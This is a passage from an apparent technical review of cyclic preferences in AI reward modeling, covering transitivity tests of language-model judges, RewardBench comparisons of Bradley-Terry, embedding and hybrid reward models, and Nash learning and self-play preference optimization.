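The observed shares are lower than the independent ones, especially for Mistral-Small, so the cycles are concentrated in fewer documents than expected by chance. Gupta and Kumar take this concentration as a sign that the cycles aren't random noise, though they also call the cycles sparse noise when explaining why removing them didn't consistently improve agreement with human rankings. Noise would also produce some concentration, because one mistaken verdict can create up to six cycles among eight summaries, and mistakes are more likely on documents whose summaries are about equally good.

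The most extreme document fits this account. On that document, Mistral-Small produced 17 cycles among 56 triples, or 30%. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would average 14 cycles, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so chance could easily produce 17. Position bias may also have contributed, because the judges compared each pair three times, and three comparisons can't be split evenly between two orders.

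Judges that grade answers separately produce fewer cycles than joint judges, which read both answers together, even when the method of comparing grades allows cycles. Wang and colleagues tested two methods that compare a judge's full probability distributions over grades instead of the averages. These methods can produce cycles, just as three dice can be numbered so that A usually rolls higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. But they produced negligible intransitivity compared with joint judges. We can't tell from cycle rates alone whether joint judges are detecting real cycles that separate grades miss or making errors that vary from pair to pair.

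These rates apply only to AI judges, whose biases and errors may be quite different from people's. They matter for reward modeling because a joint pairwise model trained on AI labels can learn the AI judge's errors, including cycles that a scalar reward model could not reproduce.

### Intransitivity that random choice cannot explain

Chawla and colleagues tested whether random variation around a single ranking could explain AI preferences. They had seven language models repeatedly compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four different prompts.

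The test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. The researchers first order the items by their average win rate. For any three items i, j and k in that order, the shortfall is

max( P(i,j), P(j,k) ) − P(i,k),

or zero if this is negative. If a model chooses i over j 70% of the time, j over k 80% of the time and i over k only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. Random variation also produces shortfalls, so the researchers estimate how large they should be. They fit an increasing curve that predicts each win probability from the gap between two items' average win rates, then simulate 1,000 datasets from it.

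The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task, even within a single prompt and order. For jokes and moral dilemmas, the average excess was 1 to 9 percentage points. This excess is strong evidence against a single scalar reward with any increasing link, but it doesn't measure cycles. The models did produce some cycles. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

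Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model switches between several consistent rankings, so its choices resemble those of a group of people who disagree. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with some random choices added. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

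However, a mixture of several rankings can't explain all the violations. For OLMo 3 7B's judgments of half-lives, the excess shortfall was 7.7 points, one of the largest in the study, but the mixture put almost all its weight on one ranking. Something else must have caused those violations, such as errors that occur only in particular pairs.

The factual tasks also show that stable intransitivity can be a mistake. Each city has one population, so a perfect scalar reward exists. Yet two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's fitted rankings put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the main one put it 41st. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples. A joint pairwise model could learn these preferences from enough labels, but it would reproduce DeepSeek's errors about Denver.

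For their most direct evidence about people, Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should hit. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives. This supports the idea that human votes combine different rankings, each of which a scalar reward could represent. But the detailed transitivity test results cover only the language models, and people may disagree about chatbot answers in quite different ways than they do about whom a car should hit.

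## Do more expressive scores predict real preference labels better?

On two standard benchmarks, hybrid models have scored roughly one to two percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry models trained on the same data. Preference embedding models led on the first benchmark but not consistently on its successor. Chance could explain much of these gains. The benchmarks can't show whether a model represents cycles, because a perfect scalar reward would score 100% on them. When a scalar reward does explain the preferences, a more flexible model needs more labels to predict them equally well.

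### Two sets of results on RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry and embedding models on about 80,000 preference pairs, starting from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues, who built their hybrid model on the same code, later trained new models of all three kinds. The table shows the average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories.

| Model | Gemma, original | Gemma, rerun | Llama, original | Llama, rerun |
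|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.85% | 79.76% | 90.56% | 90.46% |
| Embedding, 2 numbers | 80.33% | 80.99% | 91.37% | 91.14% |
| Embedding, 4 numbers | 80.43% | 80.79% | 91.60% | 91.08% |
| Embedding, 6 numbers | 82.29% | – | 91.86% | – |
| Embedding, 8 numbers | 81.00% | – | 91.90% | – |
| Hybrid, 2 numbers and a reward | – | 82.20% | – | 91.84% |
| Hybrid, 4 numbers and a reward | – | 81.78% | – | 91.99% |

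The largest published gain is the 7.44 points between Gemma's Bradley-Terry model and its best embedding model, but most of it depends on a weak baseline. In the rerun, the Bradley-Terry model scored 4.9 points higher than before, while the two-number embedding model gained only 0.7, so the gap shrank from 5.5 points to 1.2. The baseline improved most in the Chat category, where it got 51 more of the 358 questions right. With Llama, the two-number embedding model's lead barely changed, from 0.8 points to 0.7.

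A difference in the training loss may explain the weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues divided the embedding score by 0.1 before converting it to a probability, a value they chose by testing alternatives on a validation set. They don't describe similar tuning for the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues divided every model's score by 0.1. For a scalar reward, this is the same as multiplying all the rewards by ten. The network could learn to do that anyway, so the division doesn't change which preferences the model can represent, but it does change how quickly the predictions move during training. Neither team tested this explanation, and the two baselines may also differ by chance.

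A second problem with the original results is that the headline figures, 82.29% and 91.90%, are each the highest of 16 scores. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 embedding designs on each base model, combining four vector lengths with two optional features, the unit-length rule and the prompt-dependent scale. On Llama, the 16 designs average 91.0%, only 0.5 points above Bradley-Terry, and three score below it. Averaging all 16 is a little harsh, since the main results use both features, and the designs with both average 91.7%.

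The best Llama model's 1.34-point lead also comes almost entirely from the Chat category, where 18 more correct answers add 1.26 points to the average. The model gained 1.8 points on hard chat questions but lost 1.0 on reasoning and 0.4 on safety.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is harder because a model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Huang and colleagues report these averages over its six categories:

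| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Embedding, 2 numbers | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| Embedding, 4 numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, 2 numbers and a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, 4 numbers and a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The embedding models show no consistent advantage over Bradley-Terry, and three of the four score below it. The better hybrid leads Bradley-Terry by 1.70 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama.

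Neither team reports repeated training runs or confidence intervals, but the published percentages allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. They are consistent with a test of 1,865 questions, with 495 in the largest category and 102 in the smallest, and each category counts equally in the average. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the questions in each category, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of questions alone. At 20%, the standard error is about 1.2 points. The hybrid's lead on Llama is therefore no larger than one standard error, before allowing for any variation between training runs.

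Small changes to the hybrid have effects of similar size. Huang and colleagues removed three of its features, one at a time, and the average score changed by between −1.14 and +0.58 points. The highest Llama score in the paper, 71.25%, came from a hybrid without the full design's unit-length rule.

Including these altered versions, 15 of the 16 hybrids outscored Bradley-Terry. This is weaker evidence of a small real gain than the count suggests, because all eight hybrids on each base model are compared with the same single Bradley-Terry run. If that run scored low by chance, nearly every hybrid would beat it. Training the baseline several times with different random seeds would be a better test of the gain than trying more hybrids.

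The category scores have the same weakness. On Llama, all ten embedding and hybrid models beat Bradley-Terry on factuality and on staying focused on the question, but did worse on math. This pattern doesn't recur on Gemma, and it could be a real tradeoff or a peculiarity of one baseline run.

### A perfect scalar exists for every question

Each RewardBench question has only two responses, so a scalar reward can answer every one correctly. It can also answer most RewardBench 2 questions correctly by assigning 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the three wrong ones. These questions don't compare the wrong answers with each other, so they can't show whether preferences among the answers are cyclic.

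The remaining category, Ties, contains questions with several equally valid answers, and tests whether a model ranks them all above the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues cite the hybrid's results there as evidence that it handles complex preferences. But a scalar model can easily represent ties by giving the valid answers equal rewards. The evidence is also thin, since on Llama the hybrid got 76 of the 102 questions right and Bradley-Terry got 75.

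A more expressive model can still do better on such a test, but only by learning to rank correct and incorrect answers better. This could happen because the training labels don't fit a scalar, or because the more expressive model is easier to train.

### When the training labels don't fit a scalar

Training labels may violate the Bradley-Terry assumption even if the test labels don't. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry fit then finds the closest preferences that could have come from two independent sources, one of preferred responses and one of rejected responses. Labels from two such sources always fit a scalar reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove the converse, that for any scalar reward, some pair of independent sources would produce the same preference probabilities.

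The fit effectively depends on how often each response wins and loses, but not on which opponents it beats, so it predicts 50% for every pair in a cycle of equal majorities.

Pukdee and colleagues contrast this with a generative model, which learns the probability of each complete record of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The preference probability follows from comparing a record with its reverse:

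P(i,j) = p(i preferred, j rejected) / [ p(i preferred, j rejected) + p(j preferred, i rejected) ].

A flexible enough generative model can recover a cycle because it doesn't assume that winners and losers are independent. But it also has to learn which responses appear in the data, which a Bradley-Terry model doesn't have to learn.

This kind of misfit could lower a scalar model's benchmark score even when the preferences contain no cycles. Suppose the training data compares three kinds of answer equally often: a correct one, a polished one with a subtle error, and a clumsy one with the same error. Judges often miss the error, so only 55% prefer the correct answer to each of the others, but 95% prefer the polished answer to the clumsy one. These are the probabilities in Bertrand's three-player game, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the polished answer above the correct one. The scalar model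 would then get that pair wrong on a benchmark, even though most judges got it right. An embedding model that matched all three probabilities would prefer the correct answer.

### When the more expressive model is easier to train

Some features of the embedding model, such as the scale set by the prompt, can help only through their effect on training. When each response is represented by two numbers, the scale multiplies every score on a prompt by the same nonnegative number, so it can change the model's confidence but can't reverse which response scores higher. Yet adding the scale to the two-number models of Zhang and colleagues changed their RewardBench averages by between −0.8 and +0.8 points. Training effects and random variation can therefore produce differences about as large as most of the gains in dispute.

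The unit-length rule limits how confident the model can be, a form of regularization that discourages it from fitting noise. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the rule raised the Llama average at all four vector lengths, by 0.6 to 1.6 points, but lowered the Gemma average at three of the four. These results don't fully support their claim that the rule consistently improves models that also have the prompt-dependent scale. Developers could also limit the confidence of an ordinary scalar model, for example by restricting its rewards to a fixed range, as Huang and colleagues do with the reward in their hybrid.

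An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train a scalar reward model and use its predicted probabilities to draw a new label for every training pair, then train Bradley-Terry, embedding and hybrid models on the new labels with several random seeds each. Because a scalar reward generated these labels, any advantage the embedding and hybrid models kept over Bradley-Terry would have to come from easier training. If the advantage disappeared, the likely cause of the original advantage would be a pattern in the original labels that no scalar fits.

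Researchers could run a check that takes less compute on a hybrid they have already trained. They would add any ranking that its vectors contain to its scalar reward, then score the benchmark with that reward alone. If accuracy stayed the same, the cyclic term would have helped only during training, if at all.

### A benchmark that could detect cycles

To show that a model has learned people's cyclic preferences, a benchmark would need several answers to each prompt and many independent votes on every pair. Researchers could use the resulting preference probabilities to calculate the highest score that any scalar reward could reach. A model that clearly beat that score on unseen prompts would have to represent something that a scalar can't.

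Evidence of cyclic preferences must come from real votes. Zhang and colleagues present two sets of answers from UltraFeedback as cycles that arise without a change of criteria. In one set, three answers describe the history of an arts center in Mississippi. The paper explains each preference in the cycle by what some evaluators might prefer, but reports no votes. The answers' average ratings over the four criteria are 3.5, 3.25 and 4.25, which rank them without a cycle.

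Such a benchmark would also have to be large, because even real cycles would have little effect on overall accuracy. On a cycle of two-thirds majorities, a perfect joint model beats the best scalar ranking by only 11 points. If 10% of triples formed such cycles and the two models agreed on everything else, the joint model's overall lead would be 1.1 points. Detecting that lead at two standard errors would take about 1,100 independent votes. If only 1% of triples were cyclic, the lead would be 0.1 points and detecting it would take about 11,000 votes. Real models would disagree on many other pairs too, so it would be more efficient to confirm a set of cycles first and test the models on those.

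Accuracy can't measure context dependence that doesn't change which answer most judges prefer. For the judges who prefer brevity only when both answers are correct, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts the majority's choice in every pair, so a more expressive model can only improve on it by better predicting the sizes of the majorities. That improvement would be tiny, because the fit's average loss is only about 0.003 above the minimum.

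### What the extra flexibility costs

In the toy case that Formenti and colleagues analyze, a scalar reward generates the preferences, so assuming one reduces the number of votes needed. To calculate by how much, suppose there are K responses of nearly equal quality, with m votes on each pair. Estimating s(i,j) from the votes on responses i and j alone gives an error variance of about 4/m.

A reward estimator can also use indirect evidence. If i beats k and k beats j, that is evidence that i is better than j. Adding the estimates of s(i,k) and s(k,j) gives a second estimate of s(i,j), with a variance of 8/m because it contains two errors. It is therefore worth half as much as the direct evidence, or m/2 votes. There are K − 2 possible intermediate responses, so the total evidence is worth

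m + (K − 2) × m/2 = Km/2 votes.

With ten responses and 100 votes per pair, the reward estimator is about as accurate as if it had 500 votes on every pair. Its typical error in a preference probability is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the estimator that treats pairs separately.

Embedding models fall between these extremes. As a rule of thumb, a fitted model's average squared error is proportional to the number of values it can set independently. For ten responses, that number is 9 for a scalar reward, 17 for a two-number embedding with vectors of any length, and 45 for an unrestricted pairwise model. The embedding's typical error would then be about 3.1 points. The RewardBench results show no clear sign of this added error, since accuracy doesn't fall steadily as embeddings use more numbers. A neural network learns from thousands of prompts at once, so it doesn't have to estimate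 each response's numbers from scratch.

Assuming a scalar score reduces the number of votes needed only if the assumption is close enough to the truth. Suppose ten responses are compared in pairs. If the best scalar fit is off by 5 percentage points on a pair, estimating each pair separately is more accurate for that pair only with more than 80 votes per pair. If the fit is off by 15 points, about nine votes per pair are enough. Most preference datasets have one vote per pair, so a more flexible model can predict preferences better only by learning patterns that recur across many prompts.

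Larger errors also give an optimizer more to exploit. Suppose all ten responses are equally good, again with 100 votes per pair, and someone searches the 45 pairs for the most lopsided one. In that search, the top pair will typically have one response that seems to win about 62% of the time if each pair is estimated separately, compared with about 55% under a scalar reward.

When every pair has the same number of votes, averaging the separate estimates for each response over all its opponents gives the same ranking as the reward estimator, because both follow total wins. The extra error therefore does no harm when a developer picks the response with the best average, but it can when the choice depends on a few particular comparisons.

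Formenti and colleagues argue heuristically that pairwise preference models are easier to exploit than scalar reward models. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, because it includes no scalar model, but it does show that pairwise models make errors that a search could find. They trained five embedding-type models on separate sets of prompts, with all labels supplied by a language model. On new prompts, the models' average prediction contradicted the labels 24.3% of the time. The error rate was 8.0% in the tenth of comparisons where the models agreed most and 40.6% in the tenth where they disagreed most.

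The researchers then trained two language models, one to write responses that provoke disagreement among the five models and the other to write responses that resist it. Disagreement can flag an error when the five models reach the wrong verdict on a pair of responses and also disagree unusually strongly about it. Such errors rose from 4.4% of all pairs before training to 9.6% after it, but wrong verdicts of any kind fell from 34.3% to 19.4%.

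## What changes when a language model is selected or trained with cyclic preferences?

When preferences form a cycle that includes the top answers, every answer loses to another, so a developer can't pick a single best answer. Reasonable selection rules then give different answers, and one such rule, the Nash policy, chooses at random. Training can also favor different answers in different rounds, which a fixed scalar reward never does. Several studies report that more expressive preference models produce better language models, but none traces a gain to cycles in people's preferences.

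### Choosing from a cycle

Suppose 90% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. These shares add up to 210%, but they could add up to at most 200% if every judge had a consistent ranking. Disagreement between consistent judges therefore can't fully explain this cycle.

If the data compares each pair equally often, A has 1.3 total wins, C has 1.0 and B has 0.7. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts A first and predicts that 60% of judges prefer A to C, although 60% prefer C to A. A developer who uses a joint pairwise model to pick the answer with the highest average win rate will also choose A.

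When A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, the winner of a knockout depends on which two answers meet first. The answer that sits out the first match always wins, because it then faces the one answer it beats. If A meets B first, for example, A wins and then loses to C.

Average win rates depend on the mix of candidates, which matters because a language model often writes near-copies of the same answer. Adding copies of C lowers A's average and raises B's. With exactly four copies of C, A, B and C each win half their comparisons, counting a comparison between identical answers as half a win. With more than four, B has the highest average.

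The Nash policy uses these balanced proportions. It gives A and B one-sixth of the time each and C two-thirds of the time, and no answer beats it more than half the time. The table compares it with the other rules.

| Rule | Win rate against its strongest opponent | Win rate against A, B or C at random |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 40% | 60% |
| Always B | 10% | 40% |
| Always C | 40% | 50% |
| Knockout with a random draw | 40% | 50% |
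| Nash policy | 50% | 50% |

The Nash policy is the safest choice against an opponent who knows the policy and picks the best reply, but always choosing A does better against a random answer. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, therefore call the Nash approach more pessimistic than reward-based training and question whether it is always the right goal for a language model. When a user sees only one answer, there is no such opponent, yet the Nash policy still returns B one time in six, even though 90% of judges prefer A to B.

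### The objective of Nash learning

Munos and colleagues propose training a language model towards the Nash policy, an approach they call Nash learning from human feedback. A policy, written π, is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer to a prompt. Let P(π,π′) be the chance that a judge prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The objective is

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π,π′) ].

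The inner minimum is a policy's win rate against its strongest opponent, and the outer maximum selects the policy with the highest such rate. Because every win for one side is a loss for the other, the minimax theorem guarantees that there is a policy no opponent beats more than half the time.

In the example, always playing A gains 40 percentage points over an even split when the policy gives B and loses 10 when it gives C. The policy needs at least four Cs for every B to keep A from winning more than half the time. Always playing B gains 10 points against C and loses 40 against A, so the policy can have at most four Cs for every A. The same reasoning for C shows that A can be no more common than B. Only A, B and C in proportions of 1 to 1 to 4 meet all three conditions.

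Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the Nash policy always gives the same answer if and only if that answer beats all the others. If the policy always gave X and some Y beat X, an opponent could win by always giving Y. If X beats every other answer, any policy that sometimes gives another answer loses to one that always gives X. A Nash policy that mixes answers must use at least three, because if it used only two, always giving the stronger one would beat it.

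A cycle in the preferences does not always make the Nash policy random. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth.

The Nash policy mixes answers when no answer beats all the others, so it doesn't necessarily give each group its share. The same theorem shows that if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the policy always gives that answer and the other 49% never get their choice. Mixing therefore doesn't always preserve minority preferences, although Liu and colleagues present it as a way to do so.

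Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. The first prefers Y to X, the second X to Z, and the third Z to Y. The best scalar reward ranks X first if the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, and Y first if it is slightly larger. In both cases, the Nash policy chooses each answer with probability close to one third.

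This stability disappears when a cycle is close to breaking. In the A, B, C example, suppose the share of judges who prefer C to A falls from 60% to 50.1%. The Nash policy then gives C about 80% of the time and A about 20%. If the share falls to 49.9%, A beats both other answers and the policy always gives A. An estimate based on 100 votes has a standard error of five percentage points, so sampling noise alone could cause this jump.

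In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model before preference training. Munos and colleagues subtract τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model μ, and they prove that the resulting game has exactly one Nash policy. It satisfies

π(i) ∝ μ(i) exp( P(i,π) / τ ),

where P(i,π) is answer i's average win rate against the policy itself. If the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, a penalty of τ = 0.1 changes the Nash policy to about 39% A, 13% B and 48% C. At τ = 1 it is 36% A, 30% B and 34% C, so A is now the most likely answer, as it would be with a scalar reward. The penalty also makes a policy trained on a scalar reward give several answers, so variety alone isn't evidence that a model has learned a cycle.

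### Why training can go in circles

Finding the Nash policy by repeated improvement is difficult because the best reply keeps changing. If the language model always gives A, the best reply is C. The best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so a method that switches to the best reply each time never converges.

One solution is to train against the average of all past policies, which converges to the Nash policy, but this requires storing many versions of a large model. Munos and colleagues instead train against a blend of the current policy and the reference model. They prove that with this method, called Nash-MD, the current policy itself converges. After T steps its divergence from the penalized Nash policy is at most

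8 / [ τ² (T + 1) ].

Guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 would take about 800 steps at τ = 1 and 80,000 at τ = 0.1. The proof assumes training can set each answer's probability separately, which a neural network can't do, so the version for language models has no such guarantee.

### What survives averaging over opponents

Many training methods compare each answer with a sample of opposing answers and average the results. This gives each answer a single number, as a scalar reward model would, but the number can change from round to round.

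Self-play preference optimization, or SPPO, works this way. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates each one's average win rate against the sample. Training then raises the probability of responses with high averages. Huang and colleagues give the idealized update as

π(i) in the next round ∝ π(i) exp( η P(i,π) ),

where η sets the step size. The table applies this update to the example with η = 5, starting from equal probabilities.

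| Round | Current policy: A, B, C | Average win rates: A, B, C | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 60%, 40%, 50% | A |
| 2 | 51%, 19%, 31% | 54%, 33%, 53% | A |
| 3 | 59%, 7%, 34% | 50%, 30%, 55% | C |

C overtakes A in the third round because B has become rare, so A gets fewer easy wins. A Bradley-Terry model would keep A first in every round, because an answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent. A pairwise model's ranking can therefore change as the policy changes, even when its preferences are averaged over opponents. After three rounds the policy is 55% A, 3% B and 42% C, still far from the Nash policy.

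A pairwise preference model can help even without a cycle. In Bertrand's three-player game, A beats both opponents, but a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. The first round of SPPO also favors B, whose average win rate against an equal mix is 63%, compared with 53% for A. Once C makes up less than one ninth of the policy's answers, A has the higher average win rate, so a model that represents all three matchups can correct the mistake.

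By contrast, the cycle may have no effect on the first round. In log-odds, the example splits into a ranking part, with A at 0.60, C at 0 and B at −0.60, and a cyclic part of 1.00 in each comparison. Averaging over equally common opponents cancels the cyclic part and leaves only the ranking. In an embedding model, averaging an answer's scores against any group of opponents gives the same result as scoring it against their average vector. If that average vector is zero, the embedding term contributes nothing.

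Koriyama and Liang prove a more general version for training in which each round finds the best reply to the previous policy, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. When scores depart only slightly from additivity, the first round closely matches training on a scalar reward equal to each answer's average score. The cyclic part first affects the policy in the second round, and later rounds change the policy little. The theorem doesn't cover SPPO's update or strong cycles like the one in the example.

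The equilibrium also depends on whether a method averages win rates or log-odds. Zhang and colleagues' general preference optimization (GPO) averages log-odds. With log-odds as the payoffs, the equilibrium for the example is about 13% A, 13% B and 73% C. An opponent who always gives B would beat this mixture 52% of the time, so the mixture isn't quite a Nash policy in terms of win rates.

### Results with embedding and hybrid models

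Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models for three rounds, using preference models of two sizes. They tested the Llama models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers. The table shows results after the third round of SPPO, with answer lengths relative to those obtained with the Bradley-Terry model of the same size in the same study.

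| Study and preference model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2B: Bradley-Terry | 42.1% | 40.0% | – |
| Zhang, 2B: embedding | 45.6% | 36.1% | +17% |
| Zhang, 8B: Bradley-Terry | 40.9% | 42.6% | – |
| Zhang, 8B: embedding | 41.6% | 39.5% | +22% |
| Huang, 2B: Bradley-Terry | 41.8% | 40.1% | – |
| Huang, 2B: embedding | 43.2% | 40.3% | +6% |
| Huang, 2B: hybrid | 47.0% | 43.0% | +7% |
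| Huang, 8B: Bradley-Terry | 44.0% | 40.6% | – |
| Huang, 8B: embedding | 45.4% | 41.1% | +2% |
| Huang, 8B: hybrid | 46.3% | 40.6% | +4% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the embedding model had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, across both training methods, both model sizes and all three rounds. It had the higher length-controlled win rate in only two, both in the first round. Longer answers may be more useful, so adjusting for length could remove some real improvement. But these results are weak evidence that training with the embedding model led the language model to write better answers of a given length.

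Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average of GPO's policies from all rounds converges. Their experiments instead test the latest policy after one, two or three rounds, so they don't show whether training came close to the equilibrium.

The hybrid model's length-controlled win rate was 2.9 points above Bradley-Terry's with the smaller preference model, but the difference was less than 0.1 points with the larger one. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives a single win rate a standard error of up to about 1.8 points.

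Huang and colleagues improved the hybrid's results with a schedule that changes the weights of its two terms. In round t, the score is

(1 + λ/√t) × scalar term + (1 − λ/√t) × embedding term.

At the preferred setting, λ = 1, the first round gives no weight to the embedding term, which can represent cycles, and doubles the scalar term. The embedding term's weight rises to 0.29 in the second round and 0.42 in the third. This schedule raised the length-controlled win rate from 43.0% to 44.8% with the smaller preference model, and from 40.6% to 41.9% with the larger one. The best results on this benchmark therefore came from giving the embedding term less than half its normal weight.

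The result at λ = 2 is even more telling, because this setting makes the embedding term's weight negative in all three rounds. Training then rewards the opposite of what that term has learned, yet with the larger preference model the length-controlled win rate was 40.2%, only half a point below the rate with normal weights. The scalar term's weight also more than doubled, which may have hidden some harm from the negative weight. A cleaner test would use the hybrid's scalar reward alone in every round, at its normal weight.

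The hybrid's results on other benchmarks were mixed. With the smaller preference model and the λ = 1 schedule, it won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger preference model, the figures were 44.7% and 43.7%. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, the larger hybrid with this schedule scored 7.86, below Bradley-Terry (7.99) and the original language model (8.07).

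### Keeping the dimensions separate for longer

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. The language model writes eight responses to each prompt, and an embedding model compares them using three pairs of numbers. For each pair of numbers, the method averages each response's scores against the other seven, then rescales the eight averages to a common spread. It adds up the three results for each response, so each response again gets a single number. A monitor also reduces the weight of any pair of numbers that begins to dominate training.

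After three passes through the training prompts, the length-controlled win rate was 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for a standard reinforcement learning method with a Bradley-Terry reward. The raw win rate was also higher (48.3% against 40.5%), and the answers were 15% shorter. The choice of prompts can't explain a gap this large, although the paper reports no repeated training runs.

The paper's tests suggest that something other than cycles produced most of the gain. With one pair of numbers, which is enough to represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle, the length-controlled win rate was only 44.2%. Three pairs raised it to 56.5%, but it fell to 52.3% when they shared a rescaling and to 52.8% without the monitor. These differences fit Umer and colleagues' explanation that separate scores stop training from exploiting a single quality, such as length. But the paper doesn't test the alternative of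 using several scalar rewards, one for each quality, which could also be rescaled separately and monitored.

### What the benchmarks measure

AI judges scored all these benchmarks. Huang and colleagues had one person judge 500 pairs of answers, and the person agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 88% of them. Two other OpenAI models ranked three of the trained models in the same order as GPT-4o-mini. These checks make the rankings more credible, but they don't show whether the gains occurred on prompts where people's preferences are cyclic.

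A win rate against one fixed opponent also can't measure how close a policy is to the Nash policy. If the opponent always answered B, a policy that always answered A would win 90% of the time, while the Nash policy would win only 50%.

Munos and colleagues used a more suitable test, comparing 14 summarization models with each other and using PaLM 2 Large as the judge. One version of Nash-MD beat all 13 others, winning 59.8% of the time against a model trained on a scalar reward. A version trained only against itself narrowly lost to the scalar-reward model, winning 48.9% of the time. Three of the models form a cycle, but they are practically tied, with majorities of 51.1%, 50.1% and 50.1%. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't establish that Nash learning is better, because the two approaches used different preference models, which may also have differed in quality.
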